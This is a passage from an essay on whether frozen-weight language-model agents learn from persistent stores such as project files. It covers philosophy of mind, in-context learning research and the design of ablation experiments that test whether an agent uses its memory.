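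Adams and Maher offer another test in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think it leaves open when a mind spreads across a coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly, for what it means and whether it gets things right. The migration agent does little of this, since it cannot check its line. *Memento-Skills* comes closer because it tests the skills it rewrites. It is doubtful that this is responsibility in the philosophers' sense, but a builder can at least check whether a system corrects its own store.

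The other main objection concerns meaning. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking is a kind of causal process that involves "nonderived content". Marks on paper have derived content, because they get their meaning from the conventions of the people who use them. A thought about the museum has its meaning without anyone else supplying it. Otto's notebook therefore doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does a line of English in a project file.

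Clark has objected that picturing a conventional diagram in one's head, such as overlapping circles that stand for sets, surely counts as thinking. It is also unclear whether anything inside a language model has nonderived content either. If it doesn't, the model fails the test along with the file, and Adams and Aizawa's objection gives us no reason to judge the model rather than the whole system. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, reports that they consider extended minds logically possible but think there are none in our world. She defends the extended mind against both of their objections.

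Robert Rupert made a more empirical case in 2004, based on peculiarities of human memory that notebooks lack. People remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, and after learning to pair one word with another, they find it harder to learn a new pairing for the first word. He argued that psychologists who want to explain such effects should not group notebooks and brains together as memory. They can say that a person uses a notebook, which explains Otto's walk to the museum just as well and requires no new theory of where minds end.

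The migration agent gives Rupert some support, because it gets no such advantage from writing a line itself. Supporters of the extended mind reply that he requires memory to resemble human memory in too much detail, since a Martian whose memory lacked our peculiarities could still remember where the museum was.

Rupert's simpler description, that a fixed model uses a file, also seems to fit the agent very well, but it relies on there being an obvious user. Otto has a body and a life apart from his notebook, whereas the web shop's model has no separate existence in the shop, since thousands of other customers may be using copies with identical weights. The shop's agent differs from those copies in its documents, its tools and the code it works on. Someone who asks whether "this agent" has changed since January must mean something that includes at least one of these.

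### Searle's rule book

John Searle started a similar argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the book, copies out the characters it lists as the reply, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

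One reply to Searle was that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The frozen model corresponds to the man in Searle's room and the store to his book, so the dispute over whether to judge the model or the whole system is an old one. The analogy is poor in other respects. Searle's book never changes, so his room has nothing like the new line added on Monday. The man also knows no Chinese, so a copy of the project file would be useless to him, while the model understands the migration rule well enough to act on it, at least in a practical sense.

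Searle thought that having the man memorise the book of rules made no difference to whether he understood. For Xu and colleagues, an agent has learned a lesson only once it moves from the store into the weights. These positions are compatible, because a man who has memorised a book can use it when the book is gone, whether or not he understands it. The frozen-weights argument is therefore about what remains available to the agent, and it isn't evidence about understanding. It is also easier to settle than Searle's, because we can measure how the agent does with and without the store, while nobody has proposed a comparable measurement for the room that both sides accept.

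### Skills without memories, and memories on paper

People with severe amnesia are real cases to compare with these invented ones. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having done it before.

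Molaison plainly learned to trace the star, and he needed no record of his practice or reminders from anyone. The migration agent, by contrast, depends on its record of Monday's lessons, and without that record it performs as it did before. Dorovatas and colleagues draw on the same distinction in human memory, between memory for facts and events and memory for skills and habits, and compare an agent's long-term store to the first. The comparison supports Xu and colleagues up to a point, since practice changed something in Molaison that a store does not change in a model. It also shows that a durable skill and a usable record are separate achievements, so an agent that has only the record lacks the skill, but the record still has value.

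Other people with amnesia do rely on records. In 1997 Barbara Wilson and colleagues described J.C., a man who lost most of his ability to form new memories after a brain haemorrhage. He built up a system of notes, diaries and alarms that let him live on his own. If somebody took away his diary, he would not be able to say when his next dentist's appointment was. We would more naturally say that he had written the appointment down than that he had learned it. But a doctor deciding whether he could live alone should let him use the diary during the test, because he would have it at home.

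We can test how practice has changed a person by taking away their notes, or test how well they will manage by letting them keep everything they normally use. Someone assessing an agent can likewise test it without retrieved documents to judge the model and with them to judge the whole system, provided they make clear in the report which result is which.

The comparison with amnesia has limits. A person with amnesia has to learn the habit of opening his diary, usually through long practice. The agent's program loads the file automatically, so the model learns nothing comparable. J.C. can also notice that his diary is missing and look for it, but a model that starts without its project file may have no sign that there ever was one. And amnesia is an injury to somebody who used to form memories normally, whereas a frozen model is working as its builders intended. The similarity therefore does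 not show that an agent lacks only one component and would otherwise learn as people do.

### Input text as a temporary change of weights

The frozen-weights argument also assumes that changing the text and changing the weights are quite different. Some recent mathematics suggests that they are less different than they look. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. As a transformer processes a fragment of text, one component, called attention, mixes in information from earlier fragments. The next component multiplies the result by a table of weights. Dherin and colleagues showed that we can remove the earlier text, alter that table slightly, and get exactly the same output. In simplified notation, the alteration is:

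$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a_C - a)\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

*W* is the table of weights, *a* is attention's output for the current fragment without the earlier text, and *a_C* is its output with that text. Using single numbers instead of tables and lists, let *W* be 2, *a* be 3 and *a_C* be 4. With the earlier text, the result is 2 × 4 = 8. The formula changes the weight by 2 × 1 × 3 / 9, or about 0.67, which brings it to about 2.67. Without the earlier text, the altered weight gives 2.67 × 3, which is also 8 apart from rounding.

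The altered weight gives the wrong answer for the next fragment. Suppose *a* is 5 and *a_C* is 6 for that fragment. The right answer is 2 × 6 = 12, but the altered weight gives 2.67 × 5, or about 13.3. The original weight would need to change by 0.4 instead, to 2.4. In general, each fragment needs its own change to the weight.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to current model designs and tested it on two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Without this prompt, the altered model gave almost the same probabilities for each next fragment of text as the ordinary model did with it. But they had to calculate new weights for every fragment, and each calculation still needed the full text, because it began by running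 the ordinary model on that text and recording each layer's output. They also note that infinitely many other alterations would give the same output, and that they chose theirs partly because it was small.

Even if reading a document is equivalent to changing the model's weights, the equivalence is not by itself a sign of learning. Dherin and colleagues explain that the computer never carries out the weight change. It performs the ordinary calculation, and the result matches what a model with changed weights would have produced. The equivalence also holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of a model that has not been trained and so has learned nothing.

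A narrower experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Dherin and colleagues gave a small transformer examples of a simple numerical relationship and compared the implied weight changes with those from training it on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced errors in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This suggests that reading examples can have some of the same effects as training, at least in that setting. The result may not extend to a one-line instruction about a migration script, which is a very different input.

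Xu and colleagues discuss earlier work that likened in-context learning to gradient descent, the usual method of training. They reply that any implied change is gone at the end of the session, and that the exact match with gradient descent does not hold in modern networks. The second reply does not refute the newer results, because text can still match altered weights in modern networks even where the match with gradient descent fails. The first reply is stronger, because the model starts each new session from the same weights.

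A supporter of the whole-system view can correctly reply that the project file brings the same text back on Wednesday, and with it the same implied changes for the same fragments, but the file is what lasts. The mathematics weakens the idea that text can only steer a model while weights determine what it can do. It doesn't show that the model keeps anything, so it gives no reason to change the answer that the model alone doesn't learn.

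The work of Dherin and colleagues does suggest a way of turning one case into the other. They also combined many of these separate changes into a single fixed one, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer network trained on simple numerical tasks, the patch came closer to the effect of the original text as they calculated it from more examples, up to 100, and it also worked on new inputs. Nobody has shown that this would work for a project file in a large model. If it did, a builder could turn the migration rule into a permanent change of weights, and the agent would run the script first without the file. By the test of withholding the notes, the agent would then have learned. It might also run migration scripts in projects where they do harm, because the patch would affect every project that used the model, whereas the line in the file affects only the web shop.

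## What it means to call the behaviour pattern matching

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that could improve in two ways. In one, which he called "rote learning", the program saved positions it had encountered, each with a score calculated by looking a few moves ahead. When a saved position came up again, the program reused its score. This saved time and effectively let the program search further ahead. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score came from searching another three, the result reflected a six-move search.

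The other way was learning by generalisation. The program scored a position by multiplying each feature, such as the number of pieces on each side, by a weight and adding the results. It adjusted the weights while playing against a stable copy of itself. A new weight changed the score of every position with that feature, including positions the program had never met. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it. He had given his program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features, but not their relative weights.

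With rote learning, the program came to play good openings and to recognise many won and lost endings, but its middle game, where positions seldom repeat, hardly improved. With generalisation, it played a good middle game but weak openings.

Samuel's program could use a saved score only when exactly the same position came up. A language model can read the record of one case and act on it in another, so a language agent may have more than the weaker kind of learning, even though its store of transcripts looks more like Samuel's saved positions than like his weights. People who call this use of records "pattern matching" disagree about what the model is doing.

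### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the migration agent only matches patterns may mean that it looks up stored answers, as Samuel's program did with saved positions. They may mean that it generalises by surface similarity, treating a new case like the old case it most resembles in wording or layout. Or they may mean that the model already had the rule from its training, so the document only prompts the agent to apply it and the agent acquires nothing new.

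These claims lead to different expectations. In every row of the table, the agent has Monday's transcript and the migration rule in its input. In the last row, it also has a document that explains the unfamiliar convention.

| Situation | If it only looks up stored answers | If it generalises by surface similarity | If it only applies rules it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same job again in the web shop | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
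| A new job in the web shop | Fails, because the store holds no answer to this job | Runs the script first if the job resembles Monday's | Runs the script first, because the line points to something it can do |
| Another shop with similar code but an up-to-date database | Has nothing to use | Runs the script needlessly | Leaves the script alone if the model would have checked the database anyway |
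| A project that looks different, where somebody must rebuild a search index before the tests | Has nothing to use | Misses the connection | Finds the step as often without Monday's record as with it |
| A project with a convention unlike anything in the model's training | Fails | Copes only with cases close to a recorded one | Fails even though a document explains the convention |

Tuesday's session already counts against the lookup claim, because the job was new and the agent had to write the code for it. But we can't use it to decide between the other two claims, since under either one we would expect the agent to run the script first in the same project.

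The claims can also be true of different parts of one system. A program that selects documents by comparing embeddings works by similarity, but the model that reads those documents may use them differently. Zhao and colleagues' household agent needed similar transcripts to do well, but that doesn't show that the model copied whatever looked alike.

### Why an agent with a store is not a table of answers

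In a 1981 paper, "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works purely by lookup. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in the machine. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. For an hour, this would look like a conversation with an intelligent person. Block argued that the machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers, not just on how good they are.

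This machine would be too large to build. If the person typing has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the machine would have to store 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, which is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. The size doesn't affect Block's argument, which needs only a machine that is possible in principle, but it does matter to the claim that a real agent works this way.

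The web shop's file holds a few dozen lines, and none of them contains Tuesday's code. The migration rule doesn't contain the command that runs the script, so the model has to find the script, work out how to start it and recognise whether it succeeded. The model also can't contain a table, memorised during training, with an answer for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments, and a model with a few hundred billion weights has no room for a separate entry for each. It has to calculate its output from parts that many inputs share.

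A model could still have memorised much of what people actually ask. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested for this with sequences of random words, which are unlikely to appear in any training text. Each sequence began with a random pattern and a target word, continued with random filler, and then repeated the pattern. The model had to supply the target word. They used Pythia, a family of open research models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Every model with at least 410 million weights succeeded at least 93% of the time.

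So the models had not simply memorised the answers, but they did copy a word already in the input, which is also a kind of lookup. Such a task can show that a model uses new text, but not that it goes beyond what the text contains.

Some agents come close to Block's machine for part of their work. An agent that meets the same question twice can save its first answer and repeat it. This could account for some of the gain Zhou, Guo and colleagues found on exam questions that their system retried over several rounds. Block's argument also applies to critics who are quick to conclude that an agent only looked up its answer. If two systems can give the same answers by different means, we can't tell from a correct answer whether the agent looked it up or reasoned.

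### People also work from stored cases

Critics often contrast pattern matching with what people do, but psychologists have long had theories on which people classify things by comparing them with remembered cases. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, is the best-known of these exemplar theories. In a simple version, the chance that a person puts a new item *x* in category *A* rather than *B* is:

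$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,i)}}{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,i)} + \sum_{j \in B} e^{-c\,d(x,j)}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the new item and a remembered one, and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose a programmer sees a failed test and remembers two earlier failures. One, at distance 1 from the new failure, came from an out-of-date database. The other, at distance 3, came from a wrong password. With *c* = 1, the similarities are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, so the chance that she suspects the database is 0.37 / 0.42, or about 88%. She will usually treat new failures sensibly even though she has no rule about databases.

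The distances depend on which features she attends to. If she looks at the error message instead of the name of the test, the password failure might be the closer one, and the figure would drop to 12%. Under this model, then, people can learn which features matter as well as the cases themselves. This makes "surface similarity" an unclear criticism. The physics experts whom Xu and colleagues contrast with beginners grouped problems by principle, but they could also be described as judging similarity, using better features.

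People seem to rely on cases even when they know a rule. In an experiment by Allen and Brooks (1991), participants received an explicit rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals and practised on examples. They later made more mistakes on new animals that closely resembled a practised animal from the other category, even though the rule always gave the right answer.

Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) applies a similar idea to practice. In one task that Logan and others used, people check sums with letters, such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the alphabet and store the answer each time. On later trials, they count and try to recall each stored answer at the same time, and they use whichever result comes first. With practice they store more answers, so the first one tends to come to mind sooner, and eventually they stop counting. They go back to counting when they see a new sum,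 since they have no stored answer for it. On this account, the new employee who no longer needs the checklist on the wall may have gained many memories of following it, but no better understanding of why the steps matter.

These theories have rivals, including a model that Nosofsky himself proposed with Palmeri and McKinley in 1994, in which people form simple rules and memorise the exceptions. Xu and colleagues cite that paper when they distinguish between reasoning from examples and reasoning by rules, but the model combines the two, so it gives little support for sorting whole minds into one kind or the other.

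Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a word missing and two words to choose from. People chose the right word 71% of the time, but their success varied with details that should have made no difference. When coffee stood on a table and somebody turned on the stove, 79% of answers correctly had the coffee getting colder. When the scene had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% of answers had the stew getting colder.

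The models tended to make the same mistakes as people. The accuracy of the model that matched people best, a version of Google's Gemma with 12 billion weights, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across types of question. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They found heads that responded to the particular objects in a scene and heads that responded to the abstract relation, such as whether something was north or south of a person. Switching off the object-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

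This is good evidence that human-like answers in these models depend on content. The evidence about people is more indirect because it doesn't come from disabling parts of the brain. Some of people's mistakes may also come from reasonable guesses about what the question meant, since a reader may well assume that a sentence mentions a stove for a reason. A second group of people did tend to repeat their errors when given the same questions again, so inattention does not explain all the errors. The strongest models behaved less like people, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 90% right and GPT-5.2 getting 87%, mostly by avoiding common human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect how those models did this.

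The human evidence makes it hard to argue that pattern matching rules out learning. If Nosofsky or Logan is even partly right, storing a case and later using it on a similar one is an ordinary way for people to learn. Critics who deny that the agent learns need another reason, such as the argument from frozen weights. But the human evidence doesn't show that the agent learns either, because two systems can make the same errors even if they acquired their abilities differently. The practical warning also still stands, even if a person might make the same mistake. If the agent goes by resemblance, it will run the migration script in the shop whose database is already up to date.

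### Rules the model already had

Critics can accept that a model generalises well and still deny that it has acquired anything. In a 2022 experiment, Min and colleagues gave models worked examples of classification tasks with shuffled labels, so that a favourable review might be labelled "negative". According to Niu and colleagues' summary, the models could often still classify new items correctly. They are very unlikely to have picked up the connection between reviews and labels from these examples. More likely, they already knew how to do the task and used the examples to identify it.

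A year later, Wei and colleagues found that this depended on model size. Small models relied heavily on the labels' ordinary meanings, while large ones could use labels unrelated to the content. Shuffling the labels also reduces accuracy much more when the examples are the only source of the answer. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an artificial classification task on which a transformer reached 78.3% accuracy, but only 49.6%, about chance, with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to the same level when the researchers froze the attention weights that the network uses to compare items. The network needed a measure of similarity suited to the task rather than an arbitrary one.

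Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) gave the critics' claim a mathematical form in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assumed that a model's training text comes from a mixture of many hidden tasks. With some milder assumptions added, they proved that a frozen model can pick up one of those tasks from a limited number of examples in its input. They concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". This conclusion closely fits their assumption, since the right task is already in the training mixture and the model only has to identify it. The proof doesn't establish whether a model can or can't pick up a task outside the mixture.

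In the migration example, the critics are right that the skill wasn't new, because the model could already run a script. But they are wrong about the state of the shop's database, which only Monday's failure revealed. Most condensed lessons probably also combine a new local fact or preference with a procedure the model already knew for acting on it.

A store may also contribute less than its owners suppose. LEGO-Prover proves mathematical theorems and keeps a library of lemmas, small proven results that it might reuse. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026) reports no evidence that the system reused its saved lemmas directly, and some evidence that it did not reuse them in modified form either. Among systems of this type, apparent gains often vanished or reversed once the comparison accounted for the amount of computation used. If a system improves without using its library, the library did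 not cause the improvement, and extra attempts by the same frozen model are a more likely explanation.

### How far examples in the input carry a model

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the most direct study of whether a model can acquire something from its input. De Wynter uses the PAC standard of learning, under which a rule drawn from some cases must probably have a low error on others. That standard doesn't restrict how a learner works or where it stores what it learns. He therefore treats the frozen model together with its instructions and examples as the learner, and the examples as its sample. He argues that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. Experiments are needed to show whether it succeeds on a particular task.

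De Wynter's version of the standard is stricter than the usual one, in which the new cases come from the same source as the examples. He also requires the error to stay low when the source changes, a test many ordinary machine-learning programs would fail. Anyone who accepts the usual version can view the same results more favourably.

De Wynter tested four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, on nine tasks. In most of them, the model had to answer yes or no to a question about a string of symbols, a maze or a list of transactions. Small random generators produced the cases, so the models could not have memorised them. The input contained from 0 to 100 examples. He changed the generator settings to make the test cases less and less like the examples, in five steps from no difference to a large one. He also flipped 5% of the labels, so a model that had learned a task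 should score about 95%.

The table gives results for five of the tasks. The third column is the average across models for the best way of presenting the task. The last column is the best result from a conventional program such as a small neural network.

| Task | What the model had to decide | Best average across models | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Whether a string contains "abcabb" | 94% | 87% |
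| Parity | Whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Stack | Whether a series of operations turns one string into another | 73% | 72% |
| Reversal | Whether one string is another written backwards | 61% | 72% |
| Maze | Whether a series of moves leads from start to exit | 63% | Not tried |

The models practically solved pattern matching but did poorly on mazes, scoring 31 points lower, although in theory the same simple type of machine can solve both. On a ninth task, which asked for a sum of money instead of a yes or no, the best average was 16%, and more examples made almost no difference. In most other cases, more examples helped, and the best results generally needed 50 to 100.

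The conventional program for reversal was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the stored examples most similar to a new case and copies their label. It generalises by similarity about as purely as a program can, and it beat the average language model on that task. The comparison somewhat favours the conventional programs, because they had 2,000 labelled examples and the models had at most 100.

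Accuracy fell as the test cases moved away from the examples. It fell most steeply when the prompt asked the model to reason in steps, with a fitted slope of −1.4 compared with −0.4 for examples alone, though the −1.4 figure varied widely. De Wynter takes this as a sign that the models pick up regularities in the particular examples and miss the relation that defines the task. The conventional programs also got worse on every task except parity, so the weakness isn't unique to language models.

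Another of his experiments is evidence against the idea that the models merely recognise a familiar task. He replaced the words of the instructions with random words and left the examples intact. The models did badly with few examples, sometimes scoring zero, but with many they came close to their results with proper instructions. They must have got much of what they needed from the examples, although some of the improvement came from working out the expected format of the answer.

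Niu and colleagues reached a similar middle position in a different way. A model that follows a general rule for copying should copy any words equally well. But accuracy on their copying task fell when the sequences consisted of fragments that are probably rare in training text. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between accuracy and their measure of rarity was −0.76. When they put ten random words inside each occurrence of the pattern, that model's accuracy dropped from 99.9% to 70.7%.

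In another task, each example in the input listed four words and then repeated the word from one fixed position, and the model had to repeat the word from that position in a new group. The largest Pythia model was right 90.1% of the time for the last position, 77.8% for the first, and only 22.4% for the second. Someone who understood the rule "copy the word in this position" would find the second word about as easy as the last. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but does not carry out a symbolic algorithm, which is a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it receives.

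The two studies changed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about wording. De Wynter scrambled the instructions around the examples, and the exact words mattered little to the results. Niu and colleagues changed the material that the model had to work on, and there the wording mattered a good deal. Together, the results fit none of the three claims exactly. The models do more than look up answers, and they take something from examples that their training did not supply, but this is often tied to the form of those examples.

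All these models are now old. De Wynter left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which he expected to do better but still be brittle. The models he tested also had only one attempt at each case, while a coding agent can run the tests, see that they fail and try something else. The results apply most directly to stores of raw records, from which the model has to infer a rule. If a line in the store states the rule in plain English, the model only has to judge when the rule applies.

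### How many cases a store would have to hold

Xu and colleagues try to calculate what an agent loses by relying on a store. Their theorem concerns combinations of known concepts. Suppose the web shop's software has 20 modules, and changing any two of them together requires a particular preparation before the tests. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 such pairs. The store holds records of only some of them, but the agent has to handle all 190 equally often.

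If a pair is in the store, the agent gets it right. If it isn't, the frozen model has to work out the answer from records of other pairs. Xu and colleagues assume that it manages this for at most a share *a* of the unseen pairs. With *n* pairs in the store out of *N*, the agent's overall accuracy is then at most:

$$\frac{n + (N - n)\,a}{N}$$

To reach a target accuracy *t*, the store has to cover at least this fraction of all pairs:

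$$\frac{n}{N} \ge \frac{t - a}{1 - a}$$

With *a* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.9, the fraction is 0.3 / 0.4, or three quarters. Three quarters of 190 is 142.5, so the store needs 143 pairs. We can check this by adding the 143 stored pairs to 60% of the other 47, which gives about 171 correct answers out of 190, or just over 90%.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. With 40 modules there are 780 pairs, and the store would need to hold 585 of them. The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds a stored pair. Real retrieval sometimes misses, so the store needs more records. If the agent finds the record only nine times in ten and otherwise does as well as on an unseen pair, the shop with 20 modules needs 159 records.

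Xu and colleagues compare this with a learner that changes its weights. The number of examples a suitable learner needs depends on how complicated the underlying rule is, and may not grow with the number of concepts. In their example, the rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 7 and the constant is 3, the numbers 2 and 4 give 8 + 3 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. A learner that knows the form of the rule but not the constant can work out the 3 from this one example and then answer for every other pair.

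The illustration also shows how the theorem's conclusion can fail. A coding agent that reads the same example in a document, along with the form of the rule, could write a few lines of code to find the constant. It would then get nearly every unseen pair right without any change to its weights. The number of pairs the store needs falls quickly as *a* rises. At *a* = 0.85, it needs 64 pairs instead of 143. At the target, *a* = 0.9, the formula gives zero, so the theorem no longer sets a minimum number of pairs for the store.

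At the other extreme, there may be no rule to find. If every pair of modules needs its own unrelated preparation, a frozen model and a newly trained one can both only guess at unseen pairs, so both have to see nearly every pair. Training therefore has an advantage only in subjects that are regular enough for it to capture the rule and unfamiliar enough that a frozen model can't infer the rule from the documents. Xu and colleagues suggest medical protocols that are newer than the model's training, or a company's own legal conventions. Those are plausible candidates, but Xu and colleagues don't measure the advantage in either, and the theorem does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning of a large model would be the "suitable learner" it requires. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Mosbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well to unfamiliar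 data, given the same models and examples.

The value of *a* does not follow from the weights being frozen. Xu and colleagues tried to derive a limit on it from information theory, by showing that a few examples often can't identify the right rule among many. In a correction in their appendix, they point out that this isn't enough, because two rules may agree on almost every pair, and a model that follows the wrong one may still give mostly right answers. Somebody therefore has to measure *a* unless the possible rules differ on a good share of pairs.

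The team at the web shop could do that by withholding some pairs of modules, giving the agent records of others, and counting how many of the withheld pairs it handles correctly. Suppose it gets 30 out of 50 right. The estimate is 0.6, but with so few trials the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74, which would put the number of records needed anywhere from 155 down to 117.

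The measurement would apply only to that way of using the store. The model may do better on unseen pairs when it has 140 records to compare than when it has 40, and better still if someone condenses the records into a rule such as "whenever a change touches the orders module, run the migration script first". The theorem is about the number of stored examples, and one good sentence may replace many of them. The measurement would also have to be repeated for each new model, since a store that is much too small for one model may be more than enough for the next.

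## Testing whether the behaviour depends on what the documents say

An agent may load a document and then do what it would have done without it. Anyone estimating how many new cases a store can cover first needs to know whether the agent uses the store's contents. To check this for the migration rule, the web shop's team can pick tasks on which the store could make a difference, compare the agent with and without its store, withhold only the line they are testing, and then change that line's content while leaving it in place. The last step, a content intervention, is easy to leave out. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that studies running coding agents have mostly compared an instruction file with no file and assumed that the file was correct.

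### Screening, wiping and withholding

If the model already always runs the migration script first on some task, no change to the file can make it do so more often. The team should run each candidate task several times in the reset condition, where the program wipes the store before every task, and drop the tasks that the agent always gets right. It should also drop tasks that the agent fails whatever it reads.

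Screening out tasks that the agent can solve without memory can remove many runs. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 383 runs in which a coding agent made good use of its memory. In 260 of them (67.9%), the agent had also solved the task without memory in all four of its runs. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) screened its tasks before comparing runs with and without a stored memory. The memory helped in 36.0% of cases where it contained the answer, compared with 6.8% for matched tasks where it did not. Even so, 85% of all comparisons in the study showed no difference.

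The team needs to compare the runs with the store against new runs in the reset condition, not against the screening runs. If the agent solves a task half the time, it has a one in four chance of failing two screening runs in a row, and it will still solve the task half the time afterwards. If the team used those two failures as the baseline, they would attribute to the store an improvement that was due to chance.

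These tests also need more than one run per task. In *Delivered, Not Used*, two sets of runs without memory each solved about 18 tasks that the other didn't. Adding memory gained about 17 to 20 tasks and lost about 15 to 21, so most of those changes could have come from variation between runs.

The difference between the store and reset conditions measures the effect of the whole store. To measure the effect of the migration rule, the team has to remove only that line. They should also look for other copies of the rule, because the agent may get the same fact from Monday's transcript or a comment in the code.

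### Six versions of the project file

The team then gives the agent one of six versions of the file. Each session starts from a fresh copy of the shop, with the old database and the same small request. The agent can't save new notes, because it might restore the rule after its first failed test run. The table shows how often we should expect the agent to run the script before the tests under each of three explanations of why the intact line works.

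| Version | What the file has in that place | The agent follows the meaning | Any note makes the agent more careful | A mention of the script is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The heading "Lessons from earlier sessions" and "Run the migration script before the tests" | Often | Often | Often |
| Absent | No heading and no line | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Empty heading | The heading alone | Rarely | Perhaps often | Rarely |
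| Unrelated rule | The heading and "Write dates with the year first" | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Filler | The heading and a row of symbols as long as the rule | Rarely | Perhaps often | Rarely |
| Opposite rule | The heading and "Run the migration script after the tests" | Almost never | Often | Often |

If the agent runs the script first under all six versions, the model was going to do so anyway and the screening missed it.

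The versions let the team split the effect of the line into two parts. Writing each version's name for the share of sessions in which the agent runs the script first:

$$\text{intact} - \text{absent} = (\text{unrelated} - \text{absent}) + (\text{intact} - \text{unrelated})$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having some rule there, and the second is the effect of having this particular rule. Suppose the shares are 95% with the intact line, 30% with the unrelated rule and 10% with nothing. The line then adds 85 percentage points, of which 20 come from its presence and 65 from its content.

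The presence of a document can affect a model's behaviour considerably, regardless of its content. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, cites a study of question answering in which adding random passages to the input raised accuracy by up to 35% in some configurations. *Cortex* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly drawn rule files helped Claude Code as much as carefully chosen ones on tasks it solved only sometimes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a document also shortens the input, which may by itself change the model's behaviour.

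Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) give a real example of the arithmetic in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*. They trained a small language model to decide whether an airline's customer-service agent may go ahead with an action, must check something first, or must refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.604 with the correct rule in its input, 0.315 with a random rule and 0.206 with no rule. The correct rule added 0.398, and 0.289 of that, nearly three quarters, came from its content. Length can't explain this part, because the correct and random rules were about equally long.

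The opposite rule needs more care than the others. An agent that obeys it runs the tests, sees them fail, runs the script, and then reruns the tests successfully. The team has to record which command came first, because if they only recorded whether the agent finished the job, they would conclude that reversing the rule made no difference. An agent that runs the script first despite the opposite rule is also hard to interpret. It may have ignored the line, or it may have read it, looked at the database and decided that the line was wrong.

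### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the team does measure finished jobs, and wants to tell a success rate of 40% from one of 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

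Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, so the team needs about 97 independent runs in each condition. Testing six versions of the file would take 582 runs in total.

With a better measure, the test needs far fewer runs. If the agent runs the script first 95% of the time with the line and 10% without it, seven runs of each version are enough to show the difference.

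The formula counts independent runs. Suppose the team has ten tasks and runs each one ten times. If the agent always solves some of the tasks and always fails the others, the second to tenth runs add nothing to the first, and the team has ten results instead of a hundred. In less extreme cases, the hundred runs are worth:

$$\frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

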